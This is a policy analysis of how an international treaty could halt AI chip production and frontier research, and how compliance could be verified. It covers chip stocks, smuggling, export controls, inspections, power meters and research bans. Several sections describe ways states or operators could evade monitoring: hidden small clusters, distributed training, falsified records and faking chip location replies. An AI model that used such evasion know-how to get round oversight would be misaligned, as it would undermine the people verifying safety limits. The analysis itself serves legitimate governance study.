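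Even a narrow definition of AI chips would stop a great deal of economic activity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters this year at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. A production halt also could not make exceptions for harmless uses, as export rules sometimes do, because a chip made for recommending videos can also train a language model.

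### What a halt would leave running

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were already running. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5 times a year, so each quarter's sales are about 1.26 times the previous quarter's. Starting from the 4.5 million sold in the last quarter of 2025, sales during 2026 come to

4.5 × (1.26 + 1.26² + 1.26³ + 1.26⁴) ≈ 33 million.

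That makes about 53 million by the end of 2026. The estimate is rough, because Epoch AI's figures for individual chips could be off by half in either direction and growth may have slowed a little. But at this rate, Google's 976,000 in late 2025 would have grown to 1.9 million by the third quarter of 2026, close to what Broadcom shipped.

An H100 at 50 per cent utilisation performs about 3.1×10^22 FLOP in a year, so 53 million of them could perform 1.65×10^30, enough for about 3,300 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most chips are used to serve customers, and many are in clusters too small for large training runs, so the table assumes that developers use only a tenth of the stock for those runs. The later rows assume that sales keep growing at the same rate.

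| Production stops at the end of | H100-equivalents sold by then | Grok 4-sized runs a year on a tenth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 330 |
| 2027 | 136 million | 850 |
| 2028 | 343 million | 2,100 |

Each year of delay multiplies the stock of AI chips left after a halt by about 2.5. This is the best argument for stopping production early, even if the other parts of a treaty aren't ready. But a halt at the end of 2026 would still leave large amounts of computing power in individual buildings. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by the comparison with Horinger, and could repeat Grok 4's training in about five days.

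How long the stock would last depends on how long each chip lasts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that chips last several years and notes that people in the industry disagree. If every chip worked for exactly five years and production halted at the end of 2026, about 46 million of the 53 million would still be running at the end of 2029 and 33 million at the end of 2030, because owners bought most of them in 2026. The last would fail in 2031. In practice, some would break earlier, but owners would also keep old chips longer than they do now. They usually replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and after a halt there would be no newer ones.

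A production halt in 2026 would eventually limit the size of training runs, but it would do little to hold back the largest ones for about two years. A company with a tenth of the stock of AI chips could spend a year on a single run 330 times the size of Grok 4's. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds, developers would reach this size around early 2029. Competition between customers and researchers for a fixed number of chips would have an effect sooner.

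A production halt would slow overall progress before then. In 2026, the stock grew about 2.65 times. Combined with the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, that amounts to an eightfold gain. If the stock were frozen, the gain would be threefold, so progress measured in doublings would be about half as fast. That may be worth having, but a production halt by itself would delay ASI rather than prevent it.

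### What export controls have shown

The closest real-world test is the American attempt, since October 2022, to keep the best AI chips out of China. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The controls don't fully explain this gap, because American companies also spend far more, but the restrictions on HBM in particular seem to have held back Huawei.

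Smugglers have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods to reach this figure. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion. This method gave a median of 530,000. They then estimated the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000.

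Some alleged smuggling cases are very large. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

The smuggled chips were about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which is a small failure for controls meant to preserve an American lead. But smuggling on that scale would defeat a treaty meant to prevent any covert project, because the chips made up about a third of China's computing power and were enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips each.

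Smuggling is a bigger problem for a treaty that keeps factories open than for a production halt. Export controls let TSMC make millions of chips and are meant to restrict who gets them. Enforcing Article VI of the MIRI draft would also require tracking every chip to its destination. If production stopped, smugglers would have only existing chips to move.

Renting restricted chips has been easier for Chinese companies than smuggling them, because a company could legally use the chips over the internet as long as they stayed in someone else's data centre abroad. Megaspeed provided this service from Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the bill has passed the House.

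American policy has also been unsteady. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. The H200 is as fast at arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory, so this was a large concession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Officials approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and three people told The Information that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up the licences.

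The Chinese government then blocked most of the imports itself. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 chips each, but in November about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

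The chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than Huawei would produce in a year at its late-2025 rate. Beijing was apparently willing to leave them there so that Chinese companies would buy Chinese chips. Cutting off China's supplies may therefore not force it to halt production, since its government has already accepted a shortage to become independent sooner.

In November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres may still run recommendation systems for Chinese shops and social networks. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also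 need a licence, because officials think the risk of diversion there is unusually high. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if they report the transactions.

The rule took effect on 19 November, three days after officials filed it, without the usual public comment. The American government can therefore act fast on chips, and its rules bind factories in Taiwan as well as companies at home. Enforcement will take longer because data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until the middle of February 2027, to obtain a licence.

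## Checking the chips that already exist

If production stopped at the end of 2026, companies would already have sold about 53 million H100-equivalents, and any treaty that limits training would depend on checking them. Inspectors would have to find the chips, make sure they stay where they are, and confirm that their owners use them only for what the treaty allows.

Governments could find the biggest sites now and guard them with people and cameras. It is much harder to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets, and researchers have not finished most of the technology for that.

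### Finding the chips

Officials would start the search by comparing the clusters that owners declare with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Scher and colleagues expect even a classified government project to have bought its chips through a channel that left records. Foreign inspectors could spot-check the records instead of reading all of them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. A government that can demand customs files and invoices would do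 much better, but it would still have trouble with smuggled chips, because their paperwork names the wrong owner.

Electricity use can also help inspectors find large data centres. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs a substation and large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite pictures. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. A few other kinds of plant, such as aluminium smelters, use as much power, so inspectors might have to visit each one to check that it hasn't been converted into a data centre. A visit would be enough, because a large data centre is easy to recognise from the inside.

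According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites become unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks more like that of an ordinary building, and there are many more buildings to check. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per watt, so a site that stays under 10 megawatts can hold more computing power each year.

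*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND, treats satellite pictures as a supplement because a determined state could get around them. It puts more weight on tracking chips and on information from people who help build and run data centres. These include electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might reveal a violation. The paper suggests regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These measures need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks loyal staff and watches them.

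A large workforce makes a secret AI project easier to detect because each worker is a potential informant. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. These counts probably exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If AI takes over more of the engineering, a secret project will need fewer people, leaving fewer potential informants.

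The table shows how the task changes with cluster size, according to Scher and colleagues. The times assume H100s at 50 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling | How hard to find | Target date for registration | What would help a foreign government most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
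| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 | The same, plus watching the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers, watching the black market |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers, watching the black market |

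Most chips are in a few very large data centres, so inspectors would be monitoring the majority of chips within days. The rest would take much longer. The MIRI draft sets a 120-day deadline for finding every cluster above its limit, but MIRI's own timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A treaty would need to choose one deadline, and two years looks more realistic.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones. They think the priority should be reversed. Governments can keep monitoring declared chips even if the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls, and they can track new chips from the factory. Finding hidden chips would fail first, because smaller buildings are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also give a reason for optimism.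 If governments control all new chips, they have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts.

### Making sure they stay where they are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares a simple way of tracking chips with a more technical one. In the simple version, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Governments could start this immediately with existing hardware, as long as the host country lets the inspectors in.

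Inspectors could check a random sample of chips each time instead of every chip. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site were missing and inspectors checked 300 randomly chosen places where chips should be, the chance of finding at least one gap would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues propose random checks from a chip's manufacture to its destruction, supported by cameras and hard-to-copy identity marks. They expect chips already in use to be harder to account for than new ones, because inspectors would have to retrace where each one has been.

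The MIRI draft would also require governments to update a register of their clusters every 90 days, with serial numbers where the chips have them, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

In the more technical version, the chip reports its own location. Servers in known places send it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the servers time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner reveals only a rough location, and nobody has to enter the building. But this method could detect a chip's move from Texas to Shenzhen and still miss a move to a warehouse across town. Anyone who extracted the key could also fake the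 replies, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before governments can rely on this method.

For the next few years, monitoring declared chips will mostly depend on inspectors and cameras. International nuclear inspectors already work this way, so there is little doubt about the method itself.

### Telling training from inference

The MIRI draft lets data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors must be able to tell whether a site is doing that or training a new one. The draft's fallback is to switch the chips off, which would remove the need for this check but leave the chips unusable. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a shutdown reliable at any declared site, because the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point.

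Scher and Thiergart propose a cheaper approach, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In training, these groups work on different parts of the data and must keep sending each other updates to the model's weights. For a large model, these updates are enormous, whereas a group of chips running a chatbot mostly sends out text. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else, which could carry a conversation but is much too slow for efficient training with other groups. They think that engineers could set this up with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would never have to look at the owner's code.

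The method works much better against very large training runs than against small ones. At 50 per cent utilisation, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 125 years to repeat Grok 4's training, but would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 91 days. To enforce a ceiling that low, inspectors would need smaller groups or additional checks. Scher and colleagues also warn that the difference in traffic holds for 2025 algorithms and could shrink.

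Limits on wiring also won't help if governments decide that some current models are too dangerous to run freely, because harmless and dangerous requests are both inference.

### Checking declared work without seeing secrets

Inspectors could learn more by asking the operator to declare every job and then testing a sample of the declarations. The difficulty is that the records contain model weights, customers' conversations and sometimes state secrets, which no operator would hand to a foreign government. Researchers have worked out a procedure that could get around this:

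1. The operator keeps a record of each job, including the code, the data and copies of the model at different stages.
2. For every record, the inspectors receive a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. They can't work backwards from the hash to the data, but if anyone changes the record later, its hash will no longer match.
3. The inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching records to a small computing facility that both governments trust.
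4. Computers there repeat the chosen pieces of work and compare the results with the records. The inspectors learn whether the records passed and very little else.
5. The inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. If a lot of time is unaccounted for, they start asking questions.

Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could trust the same facility. The inspecting country would supply and guard the computers, so it could believe the results. The inspected country would control everything that left the facility, so it could be confident that its models stayed inside. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Repeating the same job can also give slightly different numbers, so inspectors have to accept an approximate match. They need further tests to stop a dishonest operator from exploiting this, and those tests don't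 fully exist yet.

The inspectors also have to know that the operator has declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would help them check this by sitting on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world. It would remove the parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message, then hash the rest and send the inspectors only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would give the operator an exact copy of what the inspectors receive. Neither side would therefore need to trust a processor made by the other, which is important when one side's chips come from Nvidia and the other's from Huawei.

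If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96 per cent probability, however much traffic there is. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device to fit existing sites with 100,000 or more chips, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it very hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Someone would still have to guard the site against hidden transmitters, and the device would not help with undeclared sites.

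### Power meters and chips that report on themselves

A power meter is simpler than a network device and reveals less, but its readings alone can leave a lot of computing undetected. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this method on Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, and derived a formula for the largest amount of hidden computing that a power recording cannot rule out. In the worst case this was 116 per cent of the declared machine's capacity, which makes the recording nearly useless. Against an operator who was trying to cheat, at least 41 per cent could remain hidden. The figure fell to 5.9 per cent when the inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and the operator had the least freedom.

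Whether 5.9 per cent is good enough depends on the treaty. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9 per cent is 5,900 chips. At 50 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about two years and nine months to repeat Grok 4's training, but only two days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Power readings combined with reruns could therefore help enforce a high cap like Aguirre's, but they are far too imprecise for the MIRI ceiling unless inspectors have other evidence.

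More detailed electrical measurements may do better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, the experimenters hid training among declared customer requests. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also covers recognising kinds of work from physical signals. According to Baker and colleagues, hardly anyone was working on most of these problems in early 2025.

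In principle, the chip itself could provide the best evidence. Many processors have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. That software could write a signed certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. Some chips can also run a test on secret data and release only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a model confidentially this way in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

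Baker and colleagues agree that such chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but they doubt that the current ones are secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in security features of this type on Intel and AMD processors. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new software, but usually not those in the silicon. Replacing just 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre GPUs as Nvidia sold in 2023, would cost $120 billion. American inspectors would also have to trust certificates from Huawei chips, and Chinese inspectors those from Nvidia chips.

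### How soon inspectors could be ready

Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement and that the likely cheats were well-funded states. They found that verification was probably feasible even if the world needed it very soon, although the vast majority of the methods they studied would first take years of research. Both findings can be true because inspectors who can enter a data centre often need less new technology. The most promising device in their report is a secure processor that sits next to each AI chip and examines its work. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

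Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and identified six layers of verification, each of which might in principle be enough by itself. Three are technical (security features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors combined with reruns) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services). They found a plausible response to every method of evasion they could think of. But they concluded that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people could be ready with little preparation.

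Baker and colleagues' findings apply less well to the MIRI draft, because they set out to verify "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling. The paper gives good reason to think governments could eventually verify limits on frontier training, but much less reason to think they could verify a limit that a hundred chips can exceed.

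In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. Under these assumptions, they judged that nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. One way would be to install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a facility, checked by both sides, for reruns. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

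Scher and colleagues give a similar range of two to five years for developing secure on-chip mechanisms, based on an estimate from 2024. When they repeated it in late 2025, they had seen no significant progress. Once the mechanisms were ready, governments would still need a year or two to fit them to existing chips, or perhaps four years to replace the chips.

Five years of serious effort beginning in January 2027 would end in January 2032, just outside the period considered here. Little has been spent so far. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected from an announcement in 2025. Even the highest total is about what the largest American technology companies spend on computing clusters every eleven minutes. A government programme could probably move much faster, and AI might help. Baker and colleagues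 suggest AI auditors that could examine secret records and then have their memories wiped. They were unsure when AI would be good enough, but today's coding agents are certainly much closer.

A treaty that began in 2028 would therefore have to start with people on site, slow connections between groups of chips, and many machines switched off. An inexpensive and discreet system would not be ready by then. More chips could come back into use as the devices improved. The MIRI draft provides for roughly this, and the plan is workable if governments are frightened enough to pay for it.

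### When the work is spread over many sites

Most ways of finding a data centre depend on its size. If developers can divide a training run among many small sites connected by the internet, each site uses little electricity and looks like an ordinary building. Inspectors who found one site might also be unable to show that it was part of anything larger. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking individual chips rather than data centres partly for this reason, since inspectors can trace a chip from the factory to whatever kind of building it ends up in.

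MIRI admits in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that its draft's ban on distributed training would have been hard to enforce against a network of sites below the reporting limit. To estimate how serious the gap was, a MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried.

MIRI responded by adding a limit on memory. A cluster now has to be declared if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the old limit. This reduces the number of chips an undeclared site can hold. According to the simulation, a secret frontier-scale training run would then cost almost twice as much and need five times as many sites.

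The extra sites matter more than the extra money, because a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough to break a treaty would pay double. MIRI expects a network of this kind to need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Suppose there were 20,000 sites, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a report (an invented figure). If those chances were independent, inspectors would have an 86 per cent chance of hearing about at least one site. A state could lower that chance by choosing its technicians carefully, though this would be harder because it would need so many.

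This argument applies to frontier-scale training, but sixteen clusters of the largest undeclared size could still reach the draft's ceiling within weeks if they worked together efficiently. A network that small would involve very few people. The memory limit makes a secret rival to the leading models much less likely, but it does little to make the ceiling enforceable. The simulation may also underestimate how well distributed training works at untested scales, in which case a secret network would need fewer sites than MIRI expects.

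### Large sites, secret state projects and small clusters

Verification looks achievable at large declared sites, so the sceptic's claim that nobody can check compliance is too strong there. An inspector inside the building can count chips, restrict their connections and have work repeated, though Koonin is right that a training run can resemble a weather forecast from outside. The early methods would be intrusive and would leave many chips idle. Better ones would take several years of research that governments have barely begun to fund.

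Secret state projects are a more serious problem, because inspectors who missed only a small share of the chips would still miss a large number. If governments found 99 per cent of the 53 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 530,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in eleven days if someone could bring them together. That many would be hard to hide in one place, but a hidden site with 5,000 is more plausible, since satellites don't reliably detect sites that small. Such a site would need more than three years for a run the size of Grok 4's, but only two or three days to pass 10^24 FLOP.

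Intelligence services can improve the odds of finding hidden chips by mapping other countries' data centres before the agreement starts, when owners have less reason to hide them. Hidden chips would also gradually wear out, so their number would shrink if no new ones escaped control. A covert project on the scale of today's frontier would run a high risk of discovery within a few years. A project with a few thousand chips might go undetected, and it would become more dangerous if algorithms kept improving.

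Nobody has a reliable way to detect clusters of fewer than about a hundred chips. Sales records and informants would expose some of them, and fear of prosecution would keep most companies and universities within the rules. But one government could not count on a limit on clusters this small to restrain another, so a treaty whose safety depended on that limit would rely on trust.

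## Banning AI research

A limit on chips or training runs becomes weaker as algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and better data, reduces the computing that a dangerous model needs. Suppose that on the day governments sign a treaty, a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Suppose also that the requirement then falls threefold a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. Five years later, the same capability takes

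10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4×10^21 FLOP,

which is less than half the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which its owner would not have to declare, could finish the training in about three days.

This calculation assumes that research continues unhindered, which advocates want a ban to prevent. They also worry that a single invention could sharply reduce the computing AI needs, with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut computing needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. People learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

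### How fast the methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models. Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, with results ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses subjective weights and gives sixtyfold a year for matching a capability that some earlier model already had.

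A low estimate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which studied a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the data and model size fixed, methods improved about 1.6-fold a year.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after five years | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.5×10^22 | 70 days |
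| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.1×10^21 | 3 days |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3×10^20 | 2 hours |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10^19 | 11 minutes |

The last rows of the table are hard to believe because they extend a short trend too far. At sixtyfold a year, a two-year job would take less than a tenth of a second. But even the slowest rate in the table would cut the job to ten weeks, so the case for restricting research doesn't depend on the high estimates.

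### Whether a chip limit would slow research anyway

Researchers test ideas on chips, so a limit on training might also slow the discovery of better methods. The best evidence for this is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the period's main innovations, added estimates from other studies, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes, above all the transformer, that save more computing as training runs get larger. Developers who could train only small models would therefore have seen much slower progress.

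Epoch AI objects to extrapolating from these experiments, which used at most 10^18 FLOP, to runs 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks account for a large part of the progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, and that this kind of progress was greatest below the frontier. One way to catch up with little computing is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The MIRI draft would leave today's large models running, so developers could still use them for distillation.

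*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power used for the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of these innovations with no more than eight H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used one machine with eight older chips, and sixteen H100s could repeat all the experiments in their paper in about 42 minutes.

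Those figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and many ideas that work on small models fail on big ones. The computing used for a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap might then slow research noticeably. However, researchers under a cap would probably look for ideas they could test with little computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that academic labs already do this to some extent.

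Economists can't yet say whether more thinking can make up for missing chips in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares two models. In one, it largely can. In the other, which assumes that experiments must grow along with frontier models, it can't. A chip limit by itself would probably slow algorithmic progress, perhaps by a lot, but there is little reason to expect progress to stop. That might be enough for a pause of a year or two, but a halt meant to last for decades would also need some restraint on research.

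### Where the line would fall

Restricted research, in Article VIII of the MIRI draft, is work that would materially advance AI towards ASI or undermine verification. The article names four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites or evading the FLOP limits
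- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

A research division would sort this work into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would be exempt if it doesn't advance general abilities. The version of *Article VIII* in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such exemption and also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

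Efficiency research is the most common difficult case. The draft would seem to allow research that cuts the computing needed to train a model by 15 per cent, since that is hardly a dramatic reduction. But most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured saved less than half the computing, and together the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain. Officials who judged each paper separately could approve all the small steps that the ban is meant to prevent, so they would probably have to treat all efficiency research as controlled.

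Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is also hard to regulate. One purpose of a halt is to give safety researchers time, so banning their work would make little sense. But a researcher who discovers how a network does arithmetic may also discover how to train a better one. The controlled category suits this work because researchers could continue while inspectors watched for dangerous results.

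Chip design looks easier to restrict because the draft covers any improvement to AI chips, but consumer products complicate this. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions might have to cover consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently, and a maker of gaming cards could then need permission for its next product.

A narrow scientific model, such as one that predicts protein shapes, would be exempt. But methods transfer easily between applications. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and an official applying the exemption that year might well have allowed it.

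A mathematician might prove that computers can multiply large tables of numbers, a neural network's main operation, much faster. The proof could make every training run cheaper, even if the mathematician had never thought about AI. The draft has no exemption for theory. It requires a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but the mathematician would first have to recognise the proof as such a discovery.

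Most of these cases become easier if officials focus on experiments with general-purpose models and leave theory alone. Officials would miss some important ideas, but those ideas would be less dangerous if few people could legally test them.

### Finding people who break the ban

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban partly because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version of *Article IX* quotes David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI lab in 2025, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics of AI.

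The smallest figures are counts of people who can run an enormous training project. Finding a more efficient training method is a different skill, and Barnett's list suggests that someone with eight chips can often do it. So the conference figure is probably a better guide to how many people a ban would have to restrain.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Inspectors could interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. They could also place permanent auditors in companies that used to build frontier models, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would still need to know that they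 had all the code.

Whistleblowers may be more useful than any of these against a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes a similar scheme for AI, with asylum for informants and their families.

None of this would reliably catch a researcher with eight chips, whose experiments Scher considers effectively undetectable. But the researcher would have trouble using the results on a large scale, because inspectors would check training in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A government with a hidden data centre is more worrying. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that states unwilling to open military sites may also refuse access to classified research, and that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. The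 Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. Recruiting several hundred well-known AI researchers would be harder to hide, but a state could train lesser-known ones.

Much of a ban's effect would come from fear of prison and the loss of funding. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would slow yearly improvement from threefold to 1.12-fold. Over five years, computing needs would fall 1.7-fold instead of 243-fold.

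Progress would probably fall less than effort, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate each other's work. If progress depended on the square root of effort (an illustrative assumption), the computing needed to train the dangerous model would fall 5.7-fold in five years. The sixteen-chip cluster would then take about four months to train it, compared with three days if research continued unhindered. Even a ban that missed much of the research could therefore delay such a model by years.

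Governments can also pay researchers to do something else. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that other countries wouldn't recruit them to build weapons. Paying 5,000 AI researchers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. Money may appeal less to people who are already rich or who badly want to build ASI, but many researchers would presumably accept well-paid work on safety or medicine.

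### Free speech and secret science

American courts could strike down part of a research ban. The First Amendment protects speech, and judges are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a court to treat classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which would be difficult if a paper only made training 15 per cent cheaper. Ratifying a treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because treaties can't override constitutional rights.

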